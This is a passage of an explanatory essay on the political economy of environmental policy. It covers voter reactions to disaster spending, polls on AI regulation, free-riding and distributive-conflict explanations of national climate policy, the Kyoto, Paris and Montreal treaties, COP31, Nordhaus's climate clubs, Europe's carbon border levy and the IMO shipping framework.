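The $15 estimate comes from comparing places that received more preparedness money with places that received less, and places that apply for such grants may be better run in other ways. It is also an average, and the most useful projects were presumably funded first, so doubling the budget might not have earned the same return. Still, an extra dollar would be worth spending unless the estimate overstated its return at least fifteenfold.

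It is less clear that voters are myopic. Families get relief payments when they need them and know where the money came from, but a preparedness grant may go to a county office that few residents have heard of. Voters might have rewarded preparedness spending if they had known about it, and we can't tell from the election results.

John Gasper and Andrew Reeves took a more favorable view of voters in *Make It Rain?* (2011), which examined elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006. Voters punished presidents and governors for bad weather, which neither could control, but responded much more strongly to how they dealt with it. If a president refused a governor's request for disaster aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. This is evidence against the view that voters react blindly to misfortune, though it again concerns politicians' visible actions after a disaster.

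Even voters' gratitude for disaster relief fades. After the Elbe flooded parts of Germany in 2002, the governing Social Democrats gained about 7 percentage points in the affected areas, according to Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller's *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011). About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none in 2009. A government would therefore probably gain no votes from a flood wall that first stopped a flood in its eighth year.

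Voters remember a policy longer, or at least feel more strongly about it, when it burdens them locally. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), Leah Stokes studied Ontario, where the provincial government had promoted wind power. The governing party lost between 4 and 10 per cent of the vote in places near wind turbines, even though climate policy was popular in general. People who lived within about three kilometres of a turbine knew which government was responsible and voted against it. The much larger number who benefited slightly from cleaner electricity had less reason to change their vote. Opposition from a minority who will vote on the issue may therefore matter more to a politician than the approval of the majority.

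### What politicians think voters want

Politicians can't follow public opinion if they misread it. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior congressional aides to estimate how many people in their district or state supported particular policies, including limits on carbon dioxide, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. The aides' estimates were often very inaccurate. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors, and aides of all kinds tended to assume that constituents shared their own views.

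Only about a hundred aides took part, roughly a tenth of those the researchers approached. The link with business groups could also run in either direction, since an aide who thinks voters are conservative may prefer to talk to conservative groups. But a much larger study, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron's *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), found a similar error among state politicians. Among the 3,765 who responded, both parties, especially Republicans, overestimated support for conservative policies. Broockman and Skovron suspected this was partly because Republican citizens had been contacting legislators more often.

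Lobbying may not explain all of this. People in 125 countries also underestimated how many of their fellow citizens would pay for climate action, though lobbyists had not approached most of them in person. Legislators may share this mistake, or they may be anticipating a loss of support that the survey doesn't capture. If 60 per cent of a district supports a carbon tax in a poll but half of those supporters would abandon it during a campaign, an aide who guesses 30 per cent has underestimated the poll result but correctly predicted support at the election.

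### Opinion on AI

Americans who answer polls about AI mostly want more regulation. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among the public, 58 per cent said not far enough and 21 per cent said too far. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, 56 per cent said not far enough.

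In spring 2025, Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technology and national security. Respondents could choose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or to develop it as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose to keep the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. This is a better question than one that asks only whether people like safety, because it includes a trade-off. But it combines AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen passwords would choose the same answer as someone worried about catastrophic accidents.

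Support for stronger measures depends even more on the wording. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported in October 2025 that 64 per cent of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. Few people will object to waiting for proof of safety when the question leaves out how long that might take or who might develop superhuman AI first.

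None of these questions stated what regulation would cost the respondent's household or described a rival country that kept developing AI, so they can't be compared with the best climate experiments. The climate results suggest that stating a cost would reduce support considerably. The effect of mentioning a rival is harder to guess, because a country that cuts emissions alone still gets a slightly cooler climate, whereas someone who fears falling behind in AI may think that slowing down alone makes things worse.

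The answers also don't show that people will vote on the issue. When Gallup asked Americans during 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, hardly any mentioned AI. People can want stricter rules for AI and still choose candidates for their views on prices or immigration. Until more people choose candidates for their views on AI, a legislator can vote against rules that 80 per cent of the public supports and lose very few votes over it.

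## Comparisons of national climate policies: do countries wait for one another?

Most people tell pollsters that their country should cut emissions whatever other countries do. Governments may behave differently, since ministers have to answer for higher fuel bills and lost factory jobs. Researchers have compared when countries adopt climate policies, how strict those policies are, and what happens when a large country drops out of an international climate agreement. The United States has done so three times, rejecting the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 and announcing its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017 and again in 2025.

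### Before and after the United States rejected Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of industrial countries but not those of developing ones. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) used climate policy before and after the United States withdrew from the protocol to test two versions of free-riding theory against a rival theory. In the strong version, governments do nothing unless a treaty binds the others, and they change course when others do. In the weaker version, governments adopt some policies for domestic reasons but do less than they would if they could rely on other countries. In the rival theory, distributive conflict, policy depends on a struggle within each country between those who gain from it and those who lose. Policy should then change when one side gains power, and foreign governments' choices should matter little.

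The strong version of the claim that countries wait for one another fits the evidence poorly. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Sweden, Norway and Denmark followed within two years, when no treaty limited any country's carbon emissions. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which left it without the largest emitter of the time. The European Union still ratified the protocol in 2002, agreed on a carbon market in 2003 and opened it in 2005. Aklin and Mildenberger concluded that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty deals with free riding.

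Some governments did cite the United States' absence from the Kyoto Protocol. Australia gave it as a reason for refusing to ratify, and when Canada left in 2011, its environment minister complained that the protocol covered neither the United States nor China. But Australia and Canada both export a lot of fossil fuel, so the influence of coal and oil producers would explain their decisions equally well. Australia ratified in December 2007, within days of a change of government and with the United States still outside, which fits distributive conflict better than the idea that countries wait for one another.

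The usual evidence for free riding in American climate politics is the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which the Senate passed 95 to 0 in July 1997. It opposed any treaty that would limit rich countries' emissions without also setting commitments for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. On its face, the resolution was a refusal to limit American emissions while China and India benefited without limiting theirs.

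Aklin and Mildenberger saw a domestic conflict behind the vote. Robert Byrd, who sponsored the resolution, represented West Virginia, a coal state. Senators who wanted a climate treaty could also vote for the resolution, because it was not binding and left room for a treaty that covered more countries. If the exemption for developing countries had been the main obstacle, removing it should have won votes. China and India both made pledges under the Paris Agreement of 2015, though looser ones than America's, but Republican leaders in the Senate still opposed the agreement. The argument about China probably persuaded some people, however, since opponents of Kyoto kept making it.

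Bush's own reversal is better evidence for their view. As a candidate in September 2000, he promised to limit carbon dioxide from power stations. In March 2001 he dropped the promise in a letter to four senators that also attacked Kyoto for exempting most of the world. Fear of foreign free riders can't explain the reversal, because Kyoto had exempted China and India since 1997 and he had opposed the treaty throughout his campaign. But by March he held office, industry allies were pressing him to reconsider, and California was short of electricity.

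### Acting alone and still doing too little

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) objected in *Comment* that standard free-riding models imply neither reciprocity nor inaction, so the absence of both isn't evidence against the models. In the ten-country example, each country abates 1 unit without a treaty, whatever the others do, although all ten would abate 10 units each if they decided together. A researcher who counted climate laws would find that all ten had acted without waiting for one another.

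Free riding is consistent with different responses when one country stops abating. In this example, where one more unit of abatement is always worth 1 to each country, the other nine keep abating 1 unit each. Suppose instead that one more unit is worth 2 − Q/10 to each country, where Q is total abatement, so that its value falls as the total grows. Ten countries acting alone still abate 1 unit each, but if one stops, the other nine each increase their abatement to about 1.05. In Barrett's treaty model, by contrast, the remaining members abate less when one leaves.

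Aklin and Mildenberger replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (*Global Environmental Politics*, 2023). The title puts the burden of proof on those who say countries free-ride, which is partly fair. If a theory can accommodate every possible response to a withdrawal, no response is evidence for it. But the models all predict that each country does less than it would if it counted the benefits to everyone else. Testing that prediction means comparing a country's policies with their costs and benefits, which a list of adoption dates doesn't include.

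American officials have quantified part of this gap. When agencies assess a regulation, they use an official estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration counted harm worldwide, while the first Trump administration counted only harm within the United States. The US Government Accountability Office calculated in 2020 that the domestic figure was about a seventh of the global one. A government that used the domestic figure would reject many measures that would benefit the world as a whole, without considering what other countries were doing.

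Domestic conflict can lower abatement further. Suppose coal companies persuade one of the ten countries to abate only 0.4 units. Defeating the companies would add 0.6 units, bringing the country to the level that serves its own interest. If it also counted the benefits to the other nine countries, it would add another 9. In this example, distributive conflict explains why the country does less than its neighbours, but free riding accounts for 9 of the 9.6 missing units. The proportions would differ for real countries, especially large ones, but a study of why some countries do more than others could easily miss a cause that reduces abatement in all of them.

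### Owners who stand to lose everything

Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, use what people own to explain who fights over the distributive effects of climate policy and who wins. Oil fields, coal mines and cattle farms add to warming, and they lose value if governments restrict emissions. Without restrictions, warming reduces the value of coastal houses and fisheries. A miner's skills also count as an asset, since he may have to take a lower-paid job if the mine closes. In their theory, each side uses politics to defend its assets, and has more influence the more those assets are worth. They call the conflict "existential" when an owner could entirely lose something essential, as an oil company or an atoll nation might.

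In this theory, climate policy can reinforce itself in either direction, because today's policy changes how strong each side will be later. A government that closes coal mines will face fewer mine owners at the next election. If it delays instead, oil companies will grow richer, while coastal property owners will lose influence as floods reduce the value of their property.

Recent American experience suggests that such reinforcement can be slow. In August 2022 Democrats in Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy with no Republican votes. Companies then built battery and solar factories in many Republican districts, and some Republican members asked their colleagues to keep the subsidies. In July 2025 Republicans ended many of them anyway, and no Democrat voted with them. The change in who controlled Congress would explain both decisions better than anything China or Europe did.

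The theory also distinguishes free riders, who want other countries to cut emissions, from obstructors, who want nobody to cut. Colgan and colleagues call Saudi Arabia an obstructor because it has worked to undermine the UN's scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. If other countries burn less oil, Saudi Arabia may get a cooler climate, but it loses sales of its main export. Compensation might gain its support, but a treaty that punished free riders would not.

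Free riding can still decide which side wins a domestic dispute over climate policy. Suppose a country produces a tenth of the world's emissions, warming would cost its coastal property owners $100 billion, and a strict climate policy would cost its coal owners $30 billion. If the country acts alone and prevents a tenth of the damage, the coastal owners save only $10 billion. The coal owners have three times as much at stake and will probably win. If all countries act together, the coastal owners save the full $100 billion, more than three times what the coal owners lose. A researcher who interviewed the country's ministers might hear only about coal and the coast, even though the lack of foreign action had decided the outcome.

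### What one country's policy teaches others

Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found that countries were more likely to pass climate laws after other countries had passed more of them. We would expect the reverse if one country's abatement made another's less useful. The data cover national climate laws in 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024. On average, a country had a one-in-three chance of passing at least one such law in a given year. If the number of laws passed elsewhere had doubled in the previous year, that chance was about 19 percentage points higher, even after Melnick allowed for each country's own steady trend. Stricter policies abroad were also associated with stricter policies at home.

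Melnick uses these figures to probe the theory's assumptions and doesn't claim that one country's laws caused another's. That caution is justified because a fall in the price of solar panels or a new treaty could lead many countries to act within a few years of one another, even if they ignored each other. Adjusting for steady trends doesn't remove such bursts.

American presidential elections offer a sharper test, because each one changed, on a known date, what other governments could expect from a large emitter. If countries compensate for one another, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump won in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden won in 2020. In a typical month, a country had about an 11 per cent probability of adopting one. Melnick estimated that this probability fell by 2 percentage points after the 2016 election, a change that could be due to chance, and rose by 7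 percentage points after the 2020 election.

The 2016 estimate is precise enough to make an increase of more than about 2 points unlikely, so other countries probably didn't do much more to compensate for Trump's election. The 2020 estimate is harder to interpret because it uses data from about four years on either side of the election, a period that includes the pandemic. China, Japan and South Korea had also announced net-zero targets in the six weeks before Americans voted.

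Melnick explains the pattern with a model in which governments are unsure how well green investment pays and learn from one another's choices. One country moves first, and the second watches. In a simplified version, a country's benefit from total abatement A is θ√A, where θ is the return it expects, and each unit it abates costs it ½. The second country will then add abatement until the total reaches θ². If it expects a return of 3, it wants a total of 9, so it adds 7 units when the first country has abated 2. If the first country has abated 4 and the second still expects a return of 3, the second free-rides by adding only 5.

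But the first country's extra effort also shows confidence in green investment. If it raises the second country's expected return to 3.5, the second now wants a total of 12.25 and adds 8.25 units. In Melnick's model, learning outweighs free riding when governments' optimism about green investment is high relative to the risk of spending money on policies that may fail. Learning can also reduce investment, because a country that does little may convince others that green investment doesn't pay.

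Learning doesn't end free riding even when it is the stronger effect. At an expected return of 3.5, the two countries would want a total of 49 units if they decided together, four times what they provide separately. As Melnick notes in a footnote, a country that does more when others do more may still be providing too little. His correlations can't show whether it is.

Under this model, an international body could publish evidence on which policies saved money or created jobs, and governments might then do more without any threat of penalties. Other free-riding models leave out this remedy. Its effect would depend on how much governments currently underestimate the returns. Coal owners who already know that a policy will work would have no reason to change their minds.

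### Kyoto's effect on emissions

Passing a climate law doesn't guarantee that emissions fall. Governments that accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol may also have been planning to cut emissions anyway. In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) tried to separate the protocol's effect from those existing plans. They used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept Kyoto limits, because governments that join one international institution are more likely to join another, but joining the court shouldn't itself affect a country's emissions.

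Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that binding commitments under Kyoto reduced emissions within a country's borders by about 7 per cent. The strong version of free-riding theory can't easily explain this reduction, since the largest emitter had left. But carbon footprints did not fall. A country's carbon footprint is the carbon dioxide released in making what it consumes and invests in, wherever that happens. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

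*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), a later study by the same researchers, measured the carbon embodied in trade between pairs of countries. It found that countries with Kyoto limits increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without limits by around 8 per cent, and that these imports became about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive. This is carbon leakage, in which a limit in one country raises emissions in another, for example when steel production moves to a country with dirtier power stations.

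Some of this may have had other causes. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, shortly before most of the committed countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports then grew greatly. The court's members also include nearly all of Europe, so any other change that affected Europe in those years could look like an effect of the protocol. The estimates of the fall in domestic emissions and the rise in imported carbon both depend on the assumption that joining the court is unrelated to such changes.

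Leakage gives a government a reason to care about foreign policies even if its voters are willing to act alone. If half of every unit abated at home reappears as extra emissions abroad, a country in the ten-country example gains only 0.5 from each unit it abates, and will abate 0.5 units instead of 1. The European Union has responded with a charge on the carbon in imported steel, cement and some other goods, which applies to imports from January 2026. The charge suggests that the EU cares what other countries do, but it also protects European steelmakers from foreign competition, so distributive conflict could explain it too.

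### After the withdrawals from Paris

When Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017, at least one government openly held back. In July, President Erdoğan said the American decision made Turkey's parliament less likely to ratify the agreement. Turkey ratified it in October 2021, eight months after the United States had rejoined. The timing suggests reciprocity, but climate finance may also have mattered. Erdoğan had also complained that Turkey wasn't getting the finance it expected, and by the time parliament voted, the country was securing about €3 billion in loans.

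Trump ordered the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The agreement's timetable already called for new national targets that year. In September, China promised to cut its emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035, its first pledge of an absolute cut. In November, EU governments agreed to aim for a 90 per cent cut from 1990 levels by 2040, but they allowed foreign carbon credits to supply up to five percentage points of that cut and supported a one-year delay to a carbon price on heating and road fuel. Canada abolished its consumer carbon charge in 2025, but the opposition had campaigned against it since long before Trump's return.

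These decisions don't suggest that other large emitters followed the United States out, or that they tried to make up for its absence. The weaker version of free-riding theory depends on whether China would have promised 15 per cent if the Americans had stayed, which nobody can observe.

In November 2026 Turkey hosted COP31, the UN's yearly climate conference, in Antalya. The United States stayed away for the second year in a row, but according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* (2026), 196 countries sent delegates. The talks overran by two days and ended without an overarching agreement. Vasilopoulos calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009 (*COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*). The EU, the UK, Norway and several small island states rejected a draft that didn't mention fossil fuels. Russia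 and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit reference to phasing them out.

The oil exporters' positions fit Colgan and colleagues' account of obstruction. A country that only wanted to free-ride would sign a text urging other countries to burn less oil. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and Russia also objected to a separate draft decision on cutting emissions, which the conference failed to adopt. The Saudi negotiator gave a different reason, saying that Arab countries had produced less than 2 per cent of past emissions and that rich industrial countries should bear most of the responsibility.

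Accounts differ over who caused the collapse. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, mainly blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text called for a transition away from fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the draft even though it was weak on finance and on the harm they expect from the EU's carbon charge on imports. Vasilopoulos notes that some observers and activists suspected the EU of using the dispute over fossil fuels to avoid promising more climate finance. If they are right, the EU was pressing others to act while trying to limit how much it would pay.

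A handful of objectors can block a declaration that needs consensus, so its failure is weak evidence of what governments do at home. Outside the formal negotiations, around 80 countries backed a goal of meeting 35 per cent of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The goal is voluntary, and many countries want electric cars and heating anyway to save money or reduce fuel imports. Barrett's theory of treaties predicts agreements like this, which many countries support but which require little of them. Vasilopoulos cites a warning from the UN Environment Programme that the world is on course for 2.8°C of warming this century, well above the limit that governments agreed in Paris.

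Money for poorer countries is harder to explain as self-interest, and pledges fell far short. The UN's Adaptation Fund, which helps those countries prepare for floods and droughts, wants to raise at least $1.2 billion between 2026 and 2029, or about $300 million a year. Down To Earth reports pledges of about $50 million at Antalya. Each donor may have left the cost to the others, or its voters may have preferred to spend the money at home.

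## Case histories of the ozone and climate treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has almost eliminated a global pollutant, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift upwards and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and in 1990 its members agreed to stop using them by 2000. Every country has now joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover in the 2060s.

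The two main climate treaties differ from it on almost every point that the theory of free riding says should matter.

| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to change | A few chemical companies and their customers | Fuel users in rich countries | Fuel users everywhere |
| Substitutes | Cheap, once companies had developed them | Expensive for most uses | Cheap for electricity, expensive for steel and flying |
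| US gain from acting alone | Very large | Little or none | Small |
| Trade measures against outsiders | Ban on trade in CFCs | None | None |
| Payments to poorer members | A fund for the extra cost of switching | Small funds and sales of emission credits | A joint promise of $100 billion a year, later $300 billion |
| Penalties for members | Possible loss of trading rights | A tougher target next time | None |

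The trade ban stopped companies from escaping the ozone treaty by moving their CFC plants to a country outside it. It also made staying out more costly with each new member, since outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell. Members lost little by enforcing the ban, unlike countries that punish a polluter by polluting more themselves. Payments brought in other countries, including China and India, which joined only after the members had agreed in 1990 to set up the fund.

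Kyoto's penalty was much weaker. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. But it could ask for an easier target in that period or leave, as Canada did. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets. *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club* (Pomerleau, 2020) pointed out that the United States could leave the agreement without penalty.

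Countries mostly kept their Kyoto promises. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that stayed in the protocol with targets had met them, nine of them only by buying credits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had expected most EU members to miss theirs (*Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007). Many of the targets were easy. Russia had promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level when they were already 30 per cent below it, and Germany had achieved more than its promised 8 per cent cut before the treaty was signed, because East German industry had collapsed.

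### Why the United States led on ozone and left Kyoto

Sunstein argues that the United States followed its own interest on both treaties. The table gives his figures in billions of dollars. The ozone figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as cited in Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*. The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, except for the zero, which is Sunstein's own assumption.

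| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with all members complying | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal's limits, US acting alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto, with all members complying | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto's limits, US acting alone | 0 | 325 |

The two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable. The EPA counted skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165 and gave future benefits a lot of weight, which makes almost any precaution look good. But the gap is too wide for this to matter much. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefit of acting alone by a factor of fifty, the actual benefit would still have exceeded the cost. For the United States to break even on Kyoto, the benefits needed to be 27 times larger, partly because the treaty was expected to prevent only 0.03°C of warming by 2100.

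On these figures the United States gained enough from ozone protection to pay for it alone, which made the group of countries "privileged" in Olson's sense. It still had good reason to want a treaty. The EPA expected the world to lose 50 per cent of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the treaty. Acting alone would mostly have delayed the loss, because other countries' use of CFCs was growing.

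In 1987 the White House budget office was resisting strong controls to protect the ozone layer, and the EPA was pressing for them. The President's Council of Economic Advisers then calculated that the value of the lives saved far exceeded both industry's and the EPA's estimates of the cost. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) indicate that this analysis helped to settle the argument.

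The evidence for Kyoto is weaker. Nordhaus and Boyer published their estimates in 2000, three years after the Senate had voted against any treaty of Kyoto's kind. Until then, politicians could choose an estimate that suited their views. The Clinton administration put the cost at $70 to $110 a year for an average family, while an industry-funded study put it at $2,700 per household. Sunstein replies that senators needed only a rough sense that the treaty would cost a lot and achieve little. That may well be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because one can say the same of any treaty a country rejects. In a reply to Sunstein, *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, Magraw (2008) also doubted that cost-benefit analysis was reliable enough to support Sunstein's argument.

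Studies disagree about whether the ozone treaty changed what countries did or only recorded what they would have done anyway. Murdoch and Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had cut CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required, which suggests that they had their own reasons to cut. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates how CFC production rose with income between 1976 and 1988, projects that pattern forward to represent a world without the treaty, and finds that the treaty required production far below that projection. Both could be right, because rich countries had reasons to cut early, while the treaty may have had its largest effect on countries that had hardly begun to use CFCs. However, the projection assumes that without a treaty, poorer countries would have gone on to use CFCs as richer ones had, even if a better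 alternative had appeared.

### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, spent the 1970s disputing the science, and one of its executives told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". In 1986 the company came out in support of an international limit. In March 1988, days after a NASA panel had blamed CFCs for ozone loss, it promised to stop making them.

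DuPont may have supported a worldwide limit on CFCs because it expected to profit. It was better placed than its European rivals to develop substitutes, which would sell for more than CFCs, and the limit would force customers to buy them. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret. DuPont also warned that CFC production might move to countries outside the treaty, which fits this account because production there would have undercut its new products.

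Another explanation is that DuPont had little reason left to defend its CFC business. American consumers had turned against aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of them. The remaining business wasn't especially profitable, and DuPont, which sold many other products, had its reputation to protect. Sunstein finds both explanations likely but says the reasons remain unclear.

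The suspicion about secret substitutes is probably wrong. DuPont had largely shelved its research on them around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and in 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market, which regulation would create. The threat of restrictions was therefore part of why replacing CFCs cost little. If a government had waited for cheap substitutes before threatening restrictions, it might have waited a long time.

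Britain's policy on CFCs looks more like the result of distributive conflict, in which groups within a country compete over who gains and who loses, than the simple pursuit of national interest. Ozone loss put Britons at risk of skin cancer too, but their government was among the leading opponents of CFC controls. It listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large producer, and CFC exports earned the country foreign currency. By 1990 ICI had seen that it could profit from substitutes, and Britain, along with the rest of the European Community, backed a complete phase-out.

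### How much three treaties can tell us

The Montreal Protocol had nearly every advantage: few producers, cheap substitutes, large gains for the leading country, a trade ban and a fund. The Kyoto Protocol had almost none of these. Because there are so few treaties and they differ in so many ways, nobody can work out how much each advantage contributed. Sunstein warns that he has only two data points. The comparison does refute some sweeping claims, such as that countries will never pay to protect a global public good, or that no large treaty can include trade measures.

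A later amendment to the ozone treaty shows that the US Senate will accept a binding climate agreement in some circumstances. HFCs, the chemicals that replaced CFCs in many uses, don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to phase them down. The Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The deciding factor could have been that American chemical companies supported the amendment, that they had newer products to sell, or that developing countries also had to make cuts, though on a later timetable.

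### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015) argued in *Climate Clubs* that climate treaties had failed because they were voluntary, and he proposed using tariffs to penalize countries that didn't join. Each member of his "climate club" would keep its carbon price at or above an agreed level, such as $25 a tonne, through a tax or a permit market. Members would also put a uniform tariff of a few per cent on all goods from non-members. The tariff wouldn't depend on the goods' carbon content, because its purpose is to make countries join.

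In one of his examples, all the other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 price. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside, because joining would mean spending $11.6 billion more on cutting emissions to avoid only $3.4 billion more in damage to itself. With a 4 per cent tariff, it is $44.1 billion better off inside.

Most of that advantage, $36.7 billion, comes from the tariffs that the United States would charge countries still outside, and that gain disappears as they join. The United States would have a weaker incentive to stay once everyone else was in. With a 2 per cent tariff, leaving would then cost it $10 billion in trade and save it the same $8.2 billion, so it would narrowly prefer to stay.

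Nordhaus simulated 44 versions of the climate club, combining four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, including zero, and let 15 countries and regions decide whether to join. None joined without a tariff. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent was enough to bring in all 15. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, most countries preferred to pay the tariff unless it was close to 10 per cent. Across the 40 versions with a tariff, the European Union joined in 83 per cent, the United States in 70, China in 63, India in 53 and South Africa, which relies heavily on coal, in 45. These are shares of the designs he tried, so they don't measure how likely any country is to join a real club.

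The club breaks down at high prices because the cost of membership grows much faster than the price. Countries in the model cut emissions by four times as much at $100 as at $25, and each extra tonne costs more to cut than the last, so joining costs about sixteen times as much, while the loss of trade from staying out does not grow. This limitation is more serious now than in 2015. Nordhaus's central estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide was about $24, but in 2023 the EPA raised its own to $190. A club could still choose a price of $50, well above what most countries charge today.

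The main objection is that outsiders might retaliate. The model assumes that they accept the tariffs without imposing their own, and that governments first amend trade law to allow this. If outsiders did retaliate, a club would be hard to start, since the first few members would be in a trade war with everyone else. Nordhaus warned that the danger to the world trading system was so important that it had to be weighed against the benefits, and described his results as an extended example rather than a proposal.

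His model also leaves out domestic politics, and here it has already made one wrong prediction. When he started it with Kyoto's original members and no tariffs, they all went back to what they would have done alone, and he concluded that Kyoto had been "doomed from the start". But Europe stayed in and set up a carbon market. His theory is strongest in explaining why Kyoto failed to attract new commitments from large emitters.

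### Europe's carbon border levy

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the closest measure now in force to a club tariff. Since January 2026, companies that import steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity into the EU have been liable for a charge on the carbon dioxide released in producing them. The charge follows the price of permits in the EU's carbon market. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

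That deduction gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to Europe, passed a law in July 2025 to set up a carbon market. Britain plans its own border charge from 2027. Russia has instead challenged the EU's levy at the World Trade Organization.

The levy was light in its first year, 2026, because European factories still receive most of their permits free and importers get a matching allowance. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, European mills have been getting free permits for 1.4 tonnes, and a permit costs €80. The full charge would be €160, but the importer owes only about €51 for 2026. The free permits and the matching allowance shrink each year and end in 2034. The EU has also exempted anyone who imports less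 than 50 tonnes of most of these goods a year. Importers paid nothing in 2026 for the charges they incurred that year, because sales of the certificates they need don't begin until February 2027. It is too early to say how the levy has affected trade or emissions.

Nordhaus expected charges of this kind to do little to make countries join a climate agreement, because most emissions come from producing things that are not exported. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. A country could also avoid the EU's levy by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest at home. But the levy shields European producers, which makes it easier for the EU to keep its own carbon price.

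### The shipping framework

Shipping, which causes nearly 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, ought to be one of the easier cases. A single body, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), already regulates the industry, and a port can turn away a ship that breaks the rules, whatever flag it flies.

In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved a draft Net-Zero Framework. According to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), it covers ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 per cent of the sector's emissions. Ships would have to use fuels that caused less and less warming per unit of energy. Those that missed the stricter of two targets would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions above it, rising to $380 for each tonne above the looser target. The money would be used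 to reward ships that used clean fuel and to help countries exposed to climate change.

The framework never came to a final vote. In October 2025 the United States threatened countries that supported it with sanctions and visa restrictions, and members then voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year. This reversed Nordhaus's mechanism, since a large economy threatened to use its power over trade and travel to punish countries for joining an agreement rather than for staying out. Tariffs and sanctions can enforce a climate treaty only if the countries with the most market power want one.

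The framework survived another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). By late November the talks were in trouble again. Some delegations now argued that the treaty they were amending didn't allow compulsory payments at all (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026). On 4 December members put off the decision for a second time.

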